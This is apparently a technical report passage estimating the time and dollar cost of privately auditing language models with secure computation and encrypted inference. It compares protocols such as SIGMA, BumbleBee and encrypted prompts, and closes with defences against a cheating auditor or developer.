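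The developer can also choose the token under encryption, as Kanpak and Unat do. Their method finds the highest score using only additions and multiplications, and produces an encrypted vector with a 1 in the winning token's position and 0s elsewhere. The developer multiplies this vector by its token table to get the model's next input. Neither party sees the scores, and the auditor decrypts only the finished text. Letting the auditor choose instead would save only 2.2% of the developer's computing time on GPT-2 small. But when the two highest scores are nearly equal, the method can pick the wrong token. In a test on a tiny model with prompts of 40 to 52 tokens, the output differed from the unencrypted model's at one of the 13 prompt lengths.

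The same vector would let the parties grade answers privately. The auditor encrypts a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct answer, and the developer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The product's entries sum to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer can add these results over all items and return one ciphertext, so the auditor decrypts only the number of right answers.

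The auditor should round that number before sharing it. Kanpak and Unat point to a known attack that recovers the secret key of schemes like CKKS from raw decrypted values, because the small errors in those values depend on the key. A developer who recovered the key this way could read every test item.

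## What batching and reusable preprocessing save

An auditor knows every test item before the audit starts, so an audit can process a hundred items together and prepare for all of them in advance, whereas a chat service has to answer each message as it arrives. How much this saves depends on what takes up the time and money for a single item. For models with billions of weights, the saving is smaller than the published speed-ups suggest.

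### What the items in a batch share

In a batch, the parties put the messages for many items into the same rounds. A round that carries one masked number takes the same trip across the network as a round that carries a thousand. With B items in a batch, the time formula becomes

**time per item = rounds × round-trip time ÷ B + traffic per item ÷ bandwidth + computation per item**

Only the first term shrinks as B grows. Each item still needs its own masked values and ciphertexts, so its traffic stays the same.

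Huang and colleagues measured how much this helps on two BERT text models, with 4.4 and 110 million weights, and two ResNet image classifiers, with 0.27 and 25.6 million. Each party had one Nvidia A6000. They compared a comparison-based protocol built on CrypTen, function secret sharing (SIGMA for text and a related system, Orca, for images), and homomorphic encryption. The first two methods ran in batches of 128. Homomorphic encryption ran one item at a time, because the ciphertexts for a single item already strained the graphics memory.

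The online phase of the comparison-based protocol took these times per BERT-Base item:

| Round trip | Bandwidth | One item alone | Per item in a batch of 128 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms | 50 GB/s | 5.2 s | 2.0 s | 2.5× |
| 0.02 ms | 1 GB/s | 8.2 s | 5.0 s | 1.6× |
| 70 ms | 50 GB/s | 182 s | 3.4 s | 51× |
| 70 ms | 1 GB/s | 186 s | 6.7 s | 28× |
| 70 ms | 0.07 GB/s | 232 s | 50 s | 5× |

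Most of this follows from the formula. The protocol takes about 2,525 rounds, so on a 70-millisecond link a batch of 128 cuts the waiting from 177 seconds per item to 1.4. On the fastest long-distance link, that alone would give a gain of about 28 times. The rest comes from the graphics processor, which needs about 2 seconds of computation per item in the batch, instead of 5 for an item run alone. On the slowest link the gain is only fivefold, because each item requires sending 3.3 GB, which takes 47 seconds regardless of batch size.

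Larger models gain less from batching because their traffic and computation grow much faster than their number of rounds. On the fastest long-distance link, the gain was about 86 times for the small BERT model and 51 times for BERT-Base. For Llama2-7B it would be far smaller. On SIGMA's slow link, an item took 5.72 minutes online, including roughly 160 seconds of waiting for rounds. If a batch shared those rounds perfectly, each item would take about three minutes, a gain of 1.9 times. On SIGMA's fast link, rounds take only about a tenth of a second of the 23 seconds per item, so batching could help only by using the processor better.

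Memory also limits the size of a batch. SIGMA's keys take about 255 GB per item for Llama2-7B, so a batch of 128 items would need about 33 TB of keys for each party.

### Keys and cloud prices

Function secret sharing needs fewer rounds than comparisons do, about 450 for BERT-Base, so there is less waiting time to spread across a batch. Huang and colleagues found that a batch of 128 raised its throughput 25-fold on the fastest long-distance link. The gain fell to about 6.4-fold when they also counted the time to generate and deliver the keys, because each item needs about 18 GB of fresh keys per party. On the slowest link, an item took about five minutes with or without batching, nearly all of it spent on the keys.

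With both phases counted, the comparison-based protocol processed 1.6 to 5.7 times as many BERT-Base items per second as function secret sharing on all five networks. This lead may be overstated, because the comparison-based figures come from an optimised version of CrypTen that may still use a rounding method Gupta and colleagues call insecure. A secure replacement would add traffic and rounds.

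The parties can store keys in advance, but only as many as their disks hold. Huang and colleagues simulated 200 jobs over the slowest link, each running ResNet-20 on 128 images, with a new job arriving every ten seconds on average. The jobs needed about 3.8 TB of keys. When the stored keys ran out, throughput fell from about 6 images a second to 0.4, and some jobs waited more than 300 seconds. The rate fell that far because each of the 25,600 images needs about 150 MB of keys, which take about two seconds to send at the link's speed of 70 MB per second.

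An audit's items do not arrive unpredictably, so it can avoid such stalls by storing all its keys first. This requires disks large enough to hold the keys and fast enough to supply them. For batches of BERT-Base items on a 1 GB per second long-distance link, reading keys from a disk at 1 GB per second cut online throughput to 12% of normal. Using several drives with a combined speed of 10 GB per second removed nearly all of this delay.

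Batching lowers the bill only where the parties pay by the second. Huang and colleagues used Amazon's 2025 cloud prices: about $0.001 per second for a machine with one graphics processor and, for the fastest links, $0.0236 per second for the network port and $0.02 per gigabyte sent. For a BERT-Base item, these prices give roughly the following costs on the fastest long-distance link, counting one machine, one port and one party's keys:

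| Method | Time per item | Machine | Port | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one item alone | 183 s | $0.18 | $4.32 | $0.08 | $4.58 |
| Comparisons, batch of 128 | 3.6 s | under $0.01 | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.17 |
| Function secret sharing, batch of 128 | 5.9 s | under $0.01 | $0.14 | $0.38 | $0.52 |
| Encrypted prompt | 149 s | $0.15 | none | negligible | $0.15 |

Batching removes nearly all of the machine and port charges but not the eight cents for data. Function secret sharing costs about three times as much as comparisons, mostly because of its keys, although its online phase is faster. The encrypted prompt takes by far the longest of the batched options and costs the least. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that the cost of the two interactive methods depends much more on how much data they send than on how fast they run.

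The result depends on paying for network traffic by the gigabyte. Parties who own their machines and pay a flat rate for a private link would save more by cutting computation. They would also care about electricity. For the smaller models, almost half the energy used by the comparison-based protocol went to processors waiting for messages.

### Preprocessing that works for every item

Some preparation depends only on things that stay the same throughout an audit, such as the model's weights or a party's encryption keys, so the parties do it once for all items. Examples include the evaluation keys for encrypted prompts and the developer's pass over a public prefix. The evaluation keys take up to 50 GB, which adds up to about 10 MB per item in an audit of 5,153 items.

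The developer's weights are the largest input that stays the same from one item to the next. In BumbleBee, the developer multiplies them by a freshly encrypted share from the auditor for every layer of every item. In *Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the developer instead encrypts the weights and sends them once, and the auditor does the multiplication from then on.

This example uses the same two-digit arithmetic as the earlier ones. The hidden token vector is (7, 12), and the developer's weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so the correct product is 7·(1, 2) + 12·(3, 4) = (43, 62).

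1. Before the audit, the developer encrypts each row of the matrix and sends both ciphertexts to the auditor, who stores them on disk.
2. During the audit, the auditor holds the share (58, 30) of the token vector and the developer holds (49, 82).
3. The auditor multiplies the encrypted rows by its own share and adds them. Under encryption, this gives 58·(1, 2) + 30·(3, 4), which wraps to (48, 36).
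4. The auditor subtracts a random vector, (71, 15), and sends the encrypted result to the developer, who decrypts it and sees (77, 21).
5. The developer multiplies its own share by the unencrypted weights, which gives (95, 26), and adds the decrypted numbers to get (72, 47).

The auditor keeps (71, 15) as its share and the developer keeps (72, 47), which add up to (43, 62) modulo 100. The encrypted rows are safe to reuse because they contain only the weights, and the auditor draws a new random vector every time.

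Each matrix product now takes one message instead of two. In one BERT-base layer with 128 tokens, the four weight products took 32 MB, against 55 MB in BumbleBee. But BumbleBee's softmax and GELU send another 539 MB in the same layer, so sending the weights once saves only about 4% of this traffic. The larger gain is in computation, because multiplying encrypted rows by plain numbers avoids some slow conversion steps. Li, Yang and colleagues report weight products 7.2 to 12.5 times as fast as BumbleBee's on a 3-gigabit link and 2.9 to 4.0 times as fast on a 400-megabit one.

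Much of the total speed-up in *Nimbus* comes from simpler polynomials for GELU and softmax. These lower accuracy by 0.6 points on average unless the developer retrains the model slightly, which an auditor would not want. The parties can instead use *Nimbus* for the weight products and keep BumbleBee's more accurate functions. Li, Guan and colleagues, who also developed the drafting method for generated text, used this combination on Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA-7B. One of its 32 layers took 8.67 seconds for eight new tokens at 1 gigabit per second with a 10-millisecond delay each way, so a full pass would take about 4.6 minutes. BumbleBee took 7.96 minutes for eight tokens on a link with a much shorter delay.

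### How the setup cost per item falls

Encrypted weights are much larger than the weights themselves. In *Nimbus*, they take 1.26 GB for each BERT-base layer, or about 15 GB for the model. Each matrix row of up to 8,192 numbers becomes one ciphertext of about 0.23 MB, and longer rows need several. Counting ciphertexts the same way gives 270 to 300 GB for LLaMA-7B. This is an estimate because the largest layers that Li, Yang and colleagues tested were half as wide as LLaMA-7B's.

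| Items in the audit | BERT-base setup per item | LLaMA-7B setup per item | Sending time per item for LLaMA-7B at 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 GB | 300 GB | 40 min |
| 3 | 5 GB | 100 GB | 13 min |
| 40 | 0.4 GB | 7.5 GB | 1 min |
| 1,000 | 15 MB | 0.3 GB | 2.4 s |
| 5,153 | 3 MB | 58 MB | 0.5 s |

For BERT-base, Li, Yang and colleagues found that the method overtakes BumbleBee after about three items, even with the setup included, and reaches nearly its full speed-up after about 40. For LLaMA-7B, the setup is about as large as the keys SIGMA sends each party for a single item. Spread over an audit of 5,153 items, the setup adds almost nothing per item, but running each 128-token item still requires exchanging 50 to 100 GB.

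The auditor also has to read the encrypted weights from disk in every pass, because LLaMA-7B's take up 300 GB, more than fits in the memory of the machines in these experiments. At the roughly 2 GB per second that Li, Yang and colleagues measured, this takes almost two and a half minutes. Their software loads each layer while the parties compute the previous one, so some of the loading adds no time. Items in a batch can also share one read of the weights.

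Reusing the weights has two drawbacks for the developer. Each new version of the model needs a new setup, and the auditor keeps a full encrypted copy of the weights. Anyone who obtained both that copy and the developer's secret key could read the model.

### Preprocessing that works only once

The parties cannot reuse masks, Beaver triples or function-secret-sharing keys for a second item, because using a mask twice reveals the difference between the two values it hides. In the comparison example, a mask of 46 turned the hidden 83 into 29. If the next item had a 7 in the same position and the parties reused the mask, they would see 53 and learn that the two hidden values differ by 24, modulo 100. Over many items, they would learn the differences between all the values at that position, and knowing any one value would reveal the rest.

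A comparison key has the same limit, because the dealer builds it for one particular mask and a new mask needs a new key. Ma and colleagues therefore treat all preprocessing material in FuseFSS as single-use. They also give every number within an item its own mask.

In principle, a mask can be reused to cover the same number, because the parties then see the same masked value again and learn nothing new. The 48.2 GB of what appear to be weight masks in SIGMA's keys for Llama2-7B could therefore stay in place for the whole audit, which would cut the size of the keys by about 19%. The weights are multiplied by values derived from the test item, and the masks for those values must still change each time, as must the shares of the products of the two masks.

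CipherGPT's matrix products fall between the two kinds. Since the weights don't change, the parties can prepare the random numbers for many token vectors in one large run, which needs far less traffic per vector than many small runs. But the random numbers prepared for each vector can be used only once. Each token supplies one vector per weight matrix, so the one-pass audit supplies about 660,000 vectors per matrix and the long-reasoning audit 4.4 million, both short of the roughly ten million at which the method becomes worthwhile.

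### Savings on generated text

When an auditor has a reference answer, the most efficient way to handle a written answer is to check the reference in a single pass, as with LAMBADA, instead of generating a new one. *DiFR* (2025), a method for checking whether a provider ran the model it claims to run, uses the same shortcut. In the written-answer audit, this would replace 256,000 passes with 1,000 longer ones.

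A model that gives a correct answer in different words would fail an exact comparison. Comparing the probabilities of the reference answer and several wrong ones avoids this, but it tests whether the model recognises the right answer, not whether the model can write that answer.

If the model has to write the text itself, the auditor can draft tokens with a small public model and have the private model check several at once, as in the method of Li, Guan and colleagues. The private model produces a hidden probability for each of 32,000 possible tokens, and comparing all of them with the draft would have taken about as long as two or three layers of the model. Instead, the auditor uses oblivious transfer to select the probability of its drafted token, without the developer learning which, and the parties then make a single comparison. For eight drafted tokens, this took 1.45 seconds instead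 of 28.

The gain depends on how often the private model accepts the drafted tokens. Vicuna-7B accepted 24 to 58% of the tokens drafted by small public models, and 56 to 69% after those models were trained to imitate it. This training needed about a million tokens of Vicuna-7B's output.

Li, Guan and colleagues calculate the saving in steps as 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of tokens accepted. That formula assumes a draft of unlimited length. For a draft of γ tokens, each accepted independently with probability α, the expected number of tokens per step is

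**(1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)**

The best case in the tests, with eight drafted tokens and 84% accepted, works out to 5.0 tokens per step, not the reported 6.3. A pass over eight tokens takes 1.2 times as long as a pass over one, so the speed-up would be about 4.1 times.

For Vicuna-7B, the same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.9 to 2.6 with trained drafting models and 1.1 to 2.0 without. If the developer refuses to help train the drafting model, inference loses roughly a quarter to two-fifths of its speed. With the trained models, a step of about 4.6 minutes yields 2.3 to 3.1 tokens, and a 256-token answer takes between six and nine hours.

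The drafts have to stay secret. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tested a simpler arrangement in which a user's machine drafts text from private documents and sends the drafts openly to the model's owner for checking. The final answers never contained the six-digit code that the researchers had hidden in the documents, but in 5 of 48 sessions the owner received the whole code in drafts that the model rejected. An auditor's drafts could reveal test items in the same way, so the parties must enter the drafts into the protocol as secret shares, as Li, Guan and colleagues do.

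Drafting and batching both fill the ciphertexts that a one-token pass leaves mostly empty, so their gains don't multiply. Drafting fills them with more tokens from the same answer, and batching fills them with one token from each of several answers. All the tokens in a batch are useful, but with Vicuna-7B the parties would process about three drafted tokens for each one they keep.

The functions in each layer also send data in proportion to the number of tokens, so drafting can increase traffic per finished token while shortening the wait. An auditor with 1,000 independent questions should batch them first and add drafting only if the answers still take too long.

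### More machines

Using more machines shortens an audit but doesn't make it cheaper. Eight pairs of machines that each process an eighth of the items finish about eight times as fast as one pair, but the parties pay for the same number of machine-hours and gigabytes. The encrypted weights need to cross the link only once, because the auditor can copy them between its own machines.

Network bandwidth can limit the speed-up from running more pairs of machines in parallel. A 128-token item in LLaMA-7B takes an estimated one to two hours with BumbleBee, and sending its 50 to 100 GB takes 7 to 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. About nine pairs of machines would fill such a link, and a tenth would not increase throughput unless the parties also paid for more bandwidth. With faster matrix products, fewer pairs would fill the link, because each pair would produce its messages in less time.

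Adding machines or batching can't shorten the sequence of passes needed to generate a single answer. Li, Yang and colleagues count 88 communication rounds in each BERT-base layer for the weight products, softmax and GELU, compared with 124 in BumbleBee. Normalisation and the other products in attention would add more. At 88 rounds per layer, a 32-layer model needs about 2,800 rounds per pass, which would take 197 seconds on a link with a 70-millisecond round trip.

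In the written-answer audit, waiting for messages would then take at least 14 hours over 256 consecutive passes, or less than a minute per item if all 1,000 answers ran side by side. In the long-reasoning audit, it would take at least 46 days over 20,000 passes, even if every item had its own machines. Drafting at the rates measured for Vicuna-7B could cut this to 15 to 20 days. Placing the two machines close enough for a 0.5-millisecond round trip would cut it to about eight hours without drafting.

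## From published figures to hours and dollars: a 5,153-item audit of a 7B model

The closest published case to the one-pass audit comes from TRUCE, Rajore and colleagues' benchmarking platform. They used SIGMA to test Llama2-7B on LAMBADA with two rented Azure machines, each with one Nvidia H100, connected by a 24-gigabit link. Each item took 12.269 seconds, so the full test of 5,153 items takes 17.6 hours. A single machine that both parties trust needs 0.053 seconds per item, or 4.6 minutes in total.

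Turning such figures into a bill takes six steps:

1. Fix the number of tokens per item, including padding.
2. Find the seconds per item at that length and multiply by the number of items.
3. Do the same for gigabytes, counting both directions and any keys.
4. Count the machines and how long the parties rent them.
5. Look up the hourly rate for a machine and the rate for each gigabyte sent.
6. Add up **machines × hours × hourly rate + gigabytes × rate per gigabyte**.

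### Checking the measured case

The first three steps already reveal a problem with TRUCE. Its total traffic for the test is 198,997 GB, or 38.6 GB per item, but Gupta and colleagues measured 12.07 GB for a 128-token prompt with the same model and protocol.

The gap can't come from the dealer's keys, which would add hundreds of gigabytes per item. In the same tests, BERT-base used 0.79 GB per item. SIGMA's online traffic for that model is 0.99 GB at 128 tokens, and its keys take 16.84 GB per party.

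Longer prompts explain part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues report that LAMBADA's inputs are under 180 tokens, and the traffic curve for Llama2-7B gives about 18 GB at that length. Reaching 38.6 GB would take about 350 tokens.

The explanation that best fits the numbers is that Rajore and colleagues added up the bytes each machine sent and received, which counts every byte twice. The real traffic would then be 19.3 GB, which corresponds to about 195 tokens, slightly more than the longest LAMBADA input. This is a guess, since the paper gives only the total.

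The reported time is hard to reconcile with the traffic. A 24-gigabit link carries 3 GB per second in each direction, so sending 38.6 GB one way would take 12.9 seconds, longer than the entire reported time, which includes communication. The traffic fits only if it flows both ways at once. Rajore and colleagues also tested Airavata, a Hindi model of almost the same size, on another dataset. It took 12.157 seconds per item with only 15.1 GB of traffic. Even with traffic flowing both ways, the extra 23.5 GB for Llama2-7B should have added at least 3.9 seconds, but the two times differ by a tenth of a second.

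The times and the traffic therefore probably come from inputs of different lengths. Rajore and colleagues timed the trusted machine on ten samples of 100 tokens and may have timed the secure runs the same way. If so, 128 tokens would take about 16 seconds per item and the audit about 22 hours. Gupta and colleagues' time of 23.09 seconds, on an older card and a slower link, would give 33 hours. A plan should allow one to one and a half days for the online phase rather than 17.6 hours.

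The comparison with ordinary inference is even less reliable. Secure inference is about 230 times slower than ordinary inference for Llama2-7B but 1,460 times slower for Airavata, because the ordinary times differ by a factor of six even though the models are similar.

### The price without the keys

The estimates below use the 2025 Amazon rates that Huang and colleagues collected, which are $0.001 per second ($3.60 per hour) for a machine with one graphics card and $0.02 per gigabyte sent. The machine rate is for the p3.2xlarge, an older Amazon machine, and an H100 machine may well cost twice as much. For simplicity, the estimates also use $3.60 per hour for each extra graphics card and for a 64-processor server without one. These rates are assumptions, and a real audit would need current quotes.

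At these rates, two machines for 17.6 hours cost about $130. Sending 198,997 GB costs $3,980, about 30 times as much. If Rajore and colleagues counted every byte twice, the traffic costs about $2,000, still far more than the machines. Running the same test on a trusted machine costs less than a dollar, including sending the model to it.

### The price with the keys

Rajore and colleagues' figures leave out the dealer, which accounts for most of the cost. SIGMA needs 255.41 GB of keys per party for each 128-token item, or 511 GB for both parties. For 5,153 items, that is 2.63 million GB, which costs $52,600 to send. Making the keys takes 20 seconds per item, so the dealer's computation costs only about $100.

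The keys also determine how long the audit takes. On a 24-gigabit link to each party, one item's keys take 85 seconds to arrive, but the parties use them up in 12 to 23 seconds, so the audit takes 5.1 days instead of 17.6 hours.

Using the keys as they arrive and then deleting them is cheaper than storing them first and running the audit quickly afterwards. Storing the keys would take 1.3 million GB of disk space per party. At Huang and colleagues' storage rate of $0.000096 per second for 5 TB, that much space costs each party about $2,200 per day. Renting all three machines, including the dealer's, costs $260 per day.

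With keys, the one-pass audit costs about $58,000:

- $52,600 to send the keys
- $4,000 to send the online messages
- $1,300 for three machines over 5.1 days

That is about $11 per item. Reusing the masks for the weights would save about $10,000, if the software allowed it. The keys of Ma and colleagues are 20 to 24% smaller than SIGMA's on BERT and GPT models. For LLaMA-7B, the extrapolated reduction is only about 11%, which would save roughly another $5,600.

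### The same audit without a dealer

BumbleBee reports 7.96 minutes for LLaMA-7B with an eight-token prompt, but the audit's prompts have 128 tokens. The usual estimate multiplies the paper's figures by 5,153, which gives 28.5 days and 32,300 GB but doesn't account for the longer prompts.

The scaled estimate for a 128-token pass is one to two hours and 50 to 100 GB of traffic. One pair of machines would need 215 to 430 days for all 5,153 items. Rent would cost $37,000 to $74,000 and traffic $5,000 to $10,000, for a total of $42,000 to $85,000. Nine pairs sharing a 1-gigabit link would finish in 24 to 48 days at the same total cost.

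BumbleBee's bill is about as large as SIGMA's, but most of it is for machine time, so faster processors or better software would cut it substantially. Those improvements would hardly change the cost of SIGMA's keys.

### The same audit on encrypted prompts

Park and colleagues report 85 seconds for a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens on eight RTX 4090 cards. At that rate, 5,153 items take 5.1 days. Renting eight cards at $3.60 per hour each would cost $3,500 for that time. The actual cost would probably be lower, since gaming cards tend to rent for less than data-centre cards.

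Giving each card its own item is much cheaper. You et al. measured 133 seconds per item for a slightly larger model on a single RTX 4090. Eight cards working separately would finish the audit in 24 hours and cost $690. The auditor's encrypted prompts total about 2,000 GB, which costs $40. Hiding the developer's token table as well would raise that to at most about $1,200.

This makes encrypted prompts the cheapest of the three methods for single-pass audits, by a factor of more than 20 even in the worst case. But the evidence that they are accurate is weaker than it is for SIGMA, so an auditor should spend some of the saving on a trial with an open model.

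### The written-answer audit

Based on its key-size curve, SIGMA needs about 2 TB of keys per party for one 768-token item. A thousand items need about 4 million GB of keys, which cost $79,000 to send. Online traffic adds about $2,200. Sending the keys over a 24-gigabit link takes 11 minutes per item, so the audit takes 7.6 days, and the three machines cost $2,000.

With BumbleBee, the 512-token prompt pass for each item should take at least four to eight hours. The 256 single-token passes that follow take about 28 hours if the parties run one answer at a time. Running 16 answers together should cut those 28 hours to about 2.6 per item, assuming that 16 tokens from different answers take no longer than 16 from the same answer. The audit then takes 6,600 to 10,600 hours on one pair of machines and costs $48,000 to $76,000, plus $11,000 to $18,000 for traffic.

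Generating each token from an encrypted prompt takes 33 seconds on eight cards and 38 seconds on four, based on Park and colleagues' figures. Two groups of four cards therefore finish more items per day than one group of eight. An item takes 2.7 hours on four cards. A thousand items take 57 days on two such groups and cost $39,000, compared with $68,000 if all eight cards share each item. These figures are for prompts in which only the last 128 tokens are secret.

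Each encrypted answer could cost less if several answers shared the ciphertexts, which are mostly empty, but Park and colleagues timed only one answer at a time.

### The long-reasoning audit

Here the estimates rest on curves that extend far beyond anything measured, so only their order of magnitude is useful.

SIGMA would need about 700 TB of keys per party for each of the 200 items, or roughly 280 million GB across both parties. Sending the keys would cost $5.7 million and take about a year and a half on 24-gigabit links. The online traffic would cost another $150,000.

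With BumbleBee, softmax becomes the largest cost. The GPT2-base runs imply about 900 bytes of traffic for each pair of tokens in each attention head. The audit has 48 billion pairs per head and LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so the traffic comes to about 45 million GB and costs $900,000. Machine time adds at least $300,000, even with 16 answers in a batch. One answer would take over four months at about 10 minutes per batched pass, and adding machines cannot shorten that.

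Encrypted inference on four cards would take almost nine days per item and cost at least $600,000 for the whole audit. These are lower bounds because they assume that every token takes 38 seconds, although the encrypted text grows to 20,000 tokens and Park and colleagues encrypted only 128 of their input tokens.

### The three audits compared

The table assumes $3.60 per hour per machine or card and $0.02 per gigabyte. The times are for SIGMA with two parties and a dealer on 24-gigabit links, BumbleBee with one pair of machines on a 1-gigabit link, and encrypted prompts on eight cards.

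| Audit | Method | Time | Machines | Traffic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass | SIGMA with keys | 5 days | $1,300 | $56,600 | $58,000 |
| One-pass | BumbleBee | 7–14 months | $37,000–74,000 | $5,000–10,000 | $42,000–85,000 |
| One-pass | Encrypted prompts | 1 day | $690 | $40–1,200 | $730–1,900 |
| Written-answer | SIGMA with keys | 8 days | $2,000 | $81,000 | $83,000 |
| Written-answer | BumbleBee, 16 answers at once | 9–15 months | $48,000–76,000 | $11,000–18,000 | $59,000–94,000 |
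| Written-answer | Encrypted prompts | 8 weeks | $39,000 | under $500 | $39,000 |
| Long-reasoning | SIGMA with keys | 1.5 years | $140,000 | $5.8 million | $6 million |
| Long-reasoning | BumbleBee, 16 answers at once | over 5 years | over $300,000 | $950,000 | over $1.3 million |
| Long-reasoning | Encrypted prompts | over 2 years | over $600,000 | under $5,000 | over $600,000 |

Only the one-pass SIGMA row is based on measurements of a whole model at the right prompt length. The BumbleBee rows could easily be off by a factor of two.

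The ranking depends on the price of traffic. SIGMA's machines cost very little, so it would be the cheapest method for both audits with generated text if traffic were free. In the written-answer audit, SIGMA is cheaper than encrypted prompts when traffic costs less than about 0.9 cents per gigabyte.

### What changes the estimate

Cloud companies usually charge little or nothing for traffic inside one data centre and most for traffic to the open internet. The one-pass audit with SIGMA costs about $1,300 if traffic is free, $30,000 at one cent per gigabyte, and $256,000 at an assumed nine cents. The price of traffic affects the total more than any other factor, so moving the dealer into the same data centre as the two parties would save more than any published improvement to the protocol.

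**Network speed.** A slow link makes the audit longer but does not raise the traffic charge. At Gupta and colleagues' time of 5.72 minutes per item, on a link of 305 megabits per second with a 60-millisecond delay, the online phase would take 20 days. Delivering the keys over links of that speed would take about 400 days. Renting three machines for that long would cost over $100,000, more than the traffic charge.

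The one-pass audit pads every prompt to 128 tokens, but a few LAMBADA items may be longer, since their limit is 180. Padding every prompt to 180 tokens would raise the cost of sending SIGMA's keys from $52,600 to about $73,000, and padding to 512 would raise it to about $238,000. An auditor can save money by grouping items of similar length and padding each group separately, but the developer then learns roughly how long each item is.

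Larger batches reduce waiting and machine time, which make up about 2% of the cost of SIGMA's one-pass audit. They matter much more for BumbleBee's written answers, where running one answer at a time would raise the machine cost to between $230,000 and $260,000.

**Machine prices.** Doubling the hourly rate adds $1,300 to the SIGMA audit and doubles the cost of encrypted prompts. The rough machine prices used here therefore affect the estimate for encrypted prompts much more than the one for SIGMA.

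Every estimate is proportional to the number of items. Using a random 1,000 of the 5,153 items would cut the cost of the SIGMA audit to about $11,000 but more than double the standard error.

### Who pays

Cloud companies usually bill the sender for data transfer, so the parties pay unequal amounts unless they agree otherwise. In the one-pass audit with SIGMA, the auditor and the developer would each pay about $2,400, and the dealer would pay $53,000. A university or standards body that gains nothing from the audit is unlikely to act as dealer on those terms, so the contract has to say who reimburses the dealer.

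BumbleBee splits its costs almost equally between the two parties. Both need similar machines, and in Lu and colleagues' LLaMA-7B run, one party sent 3.27 GiB and the other 3.00 GiB.

With encrypted prompts, the developer does nearly all the computation and the auditor pays for little more than an upload. The developer therefore has a financial reason to ask for shorter answers, which can understate a model's ability on hard tests. The auditor can avoid a dispute over answer length by fixing it before discussing money, or by paying for the graphics cards.

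### Common errors in estimates

*PUMA: Secure Inference of LLaMA-7B in Five Minutes* (2023) reports a run of about 200 seconds, but for an eight-token prompt and one new token, and with three servers instead of two. Multiplying 200 seconds by 5,153 gives 12 days, which is an underestimate because the audit's prompts are 16 times as long. BumbleBee's eight-minute figure also comes from a shorter prompt than the audit's.

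SIGMA's time of 4.44 seconds for BERT-large covers only the online phase. Lu and colleagues calculated that delivering the keys for both parties, 45.06 GB each, takes about 12 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, roughly 160 times as long. A speed-up over a system without a dealer means little unless both figures include the offline phase.

Mixing up gigabits and gigabytes changes a time estimate by a factor of eight. If Lu and colleagues had divided 90 GB by 1 gigabyte per second instead of 1 gigabit per second, they would have got 90 seconds instead of 12 minutes. *PUMA* lists its servers as having "20GB bandwidth", which probably means 20 gigabits per second. Confusing binary and decimal gigabytes is a smaller error, about 7%, but it could add about $4,000 to the SIGMA audit.

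For LLaMA-7B with eight tokens, PUMA reports 1.794 GB of traffic and BumbleBee reports 6.27 GB. But when Lu and colleagues ran both systems on BERT-base, PUMA sent 10.77 GB and BumbleBee sent 6.40 GB. PUMA's LLaMA figure probably counts only part of the traffic, such as what one server sends. Doubling a figure that already includes both directions would overstate the traffic. Dividing the traffic by the bandwidth and comparing the result with the reported time can help show which directions a figure covers. TRUCE's 38.6 GB would take longer than the reported time if it all went in one direction, but it fits if the traffic is split between both.

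Running time is a poor guide to price. The audit takes 17.6 hours with TRUCE and uses about $130 of machine time, but the full bill is about $58,000. With encrypted prompts, an item takes 133 seconds on one card, over ten times as long as in TRUCE, but costs about 13 cents in machine time, compared with $11 in SIGMA, including its keys.

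## The extra cost when one party may cheat

The cost estimates so far assume that the auditor and the developer both follow the protocol. In systems where researchers have compared the two cases, protecting against a cheating party roughly doubles the total time and traffic and makes the online phase three to four times as long. Those comparisons use models with about 110 to 125 million weights, so a planner has to extrapolate to models with billions.

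### How either party could cheat

A developer benefits from a high score, and under a semi-honest protocol it can inflate its own. Suppose the model answers 3,607 of the 5,153 items in the one-pass audit correctly, and the parties hold that total as secret shares. If the developer adds 500 to its share before the parties combine them, the score rises from 70% to 80%, and the auditor doesn't notice because any share looks random. If the audit uses encrypted prompts instead, the developer can add 500 to the encrypted total.

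The developer could also run different weights, such as those of a larger model than the one it sells. It would then follow every step of the protocol correctly, but on the wrong model.

A dishonest auditor would try to learn the developer's weights. In a token lookup, it could enter arbitrary numbers in place of the single 1 that selects a row of the table. It could also add a small error to its share of a hidden value just before a comparison. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, describe how this leaks data. The error flips the comparison only if the hidden value lies close to the threshold, so a change in the output reveals roughly where the value lies.

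### Authenticated shares

The usual defence is to give every hidden value a tag, which is the value multiplied by a secret key. In the two-digit example, the value is 7 and the key is 37, so the tag is 259, which wraps to 59. Neither party knows the key or the tag, but both hold shares of them:

| | Auditor's share | Developer's share | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 58 | 49 | 7 |
| Key | 15 | 22 | 37 |
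| Tag | 80 | 79 | 59 |

Suppose the developer changes its 49 to 59, so that the parties reveal 17 instead of 7. Each party multiplies its key share by 17 and subtracts the result from its tag share. The auditor gets 80 − 255, which wraps to 25, and the developer gets 79 − 374, which wraps to 5. These should add up to 0 modulo 100, but they add up to 30, so the auditor stops the audit. If both parties had been honest, they would have got 75 and 25, which add up to 0 modulo 100.

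To pass the check, the developer would have to shift its tag share by 37 × 10, and it doesn't know the 37. Both parties must also commit to their results before exchanging them. Otherwise the developer could wait to see the auditor's 25 and answer with 75.

Counting modulo 100 is too weak for real use, because an error of 50 would pass whenever the key is even. Xue and colleagues count modulo a large prime and give every value three tags with separate keys. The graphics processor does each matrix product four times, once for the values and once for each set of tags. Xue and colleagues put the chance that any false value passes at about 2⁻¹⁴⁸ over four billion checks.

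Even with tags, the parties must trust the dealer. Tags show that nobody has changed a number since the dealer made it, but a Beaver triple can carry valid tags even if c is not the product of a and b.

A cheater can also always stop the protocol, even after seeing its own output. A developer could therefore abandon an audit that went badly and blame a technical fault. The contract should require the protocol to reveal the score to the auditor first and specify how an abandoned run will be treated.

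### Fixing which model the parties test

Even with authenticated shares, a developer can enter the wrong weights at the start, because each party chooses its own input. To prevent this, the developer computes a short string, called a commitment, from the weights and a random number, and publishes it before the audit. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the developer cannot later find other weights that match it.

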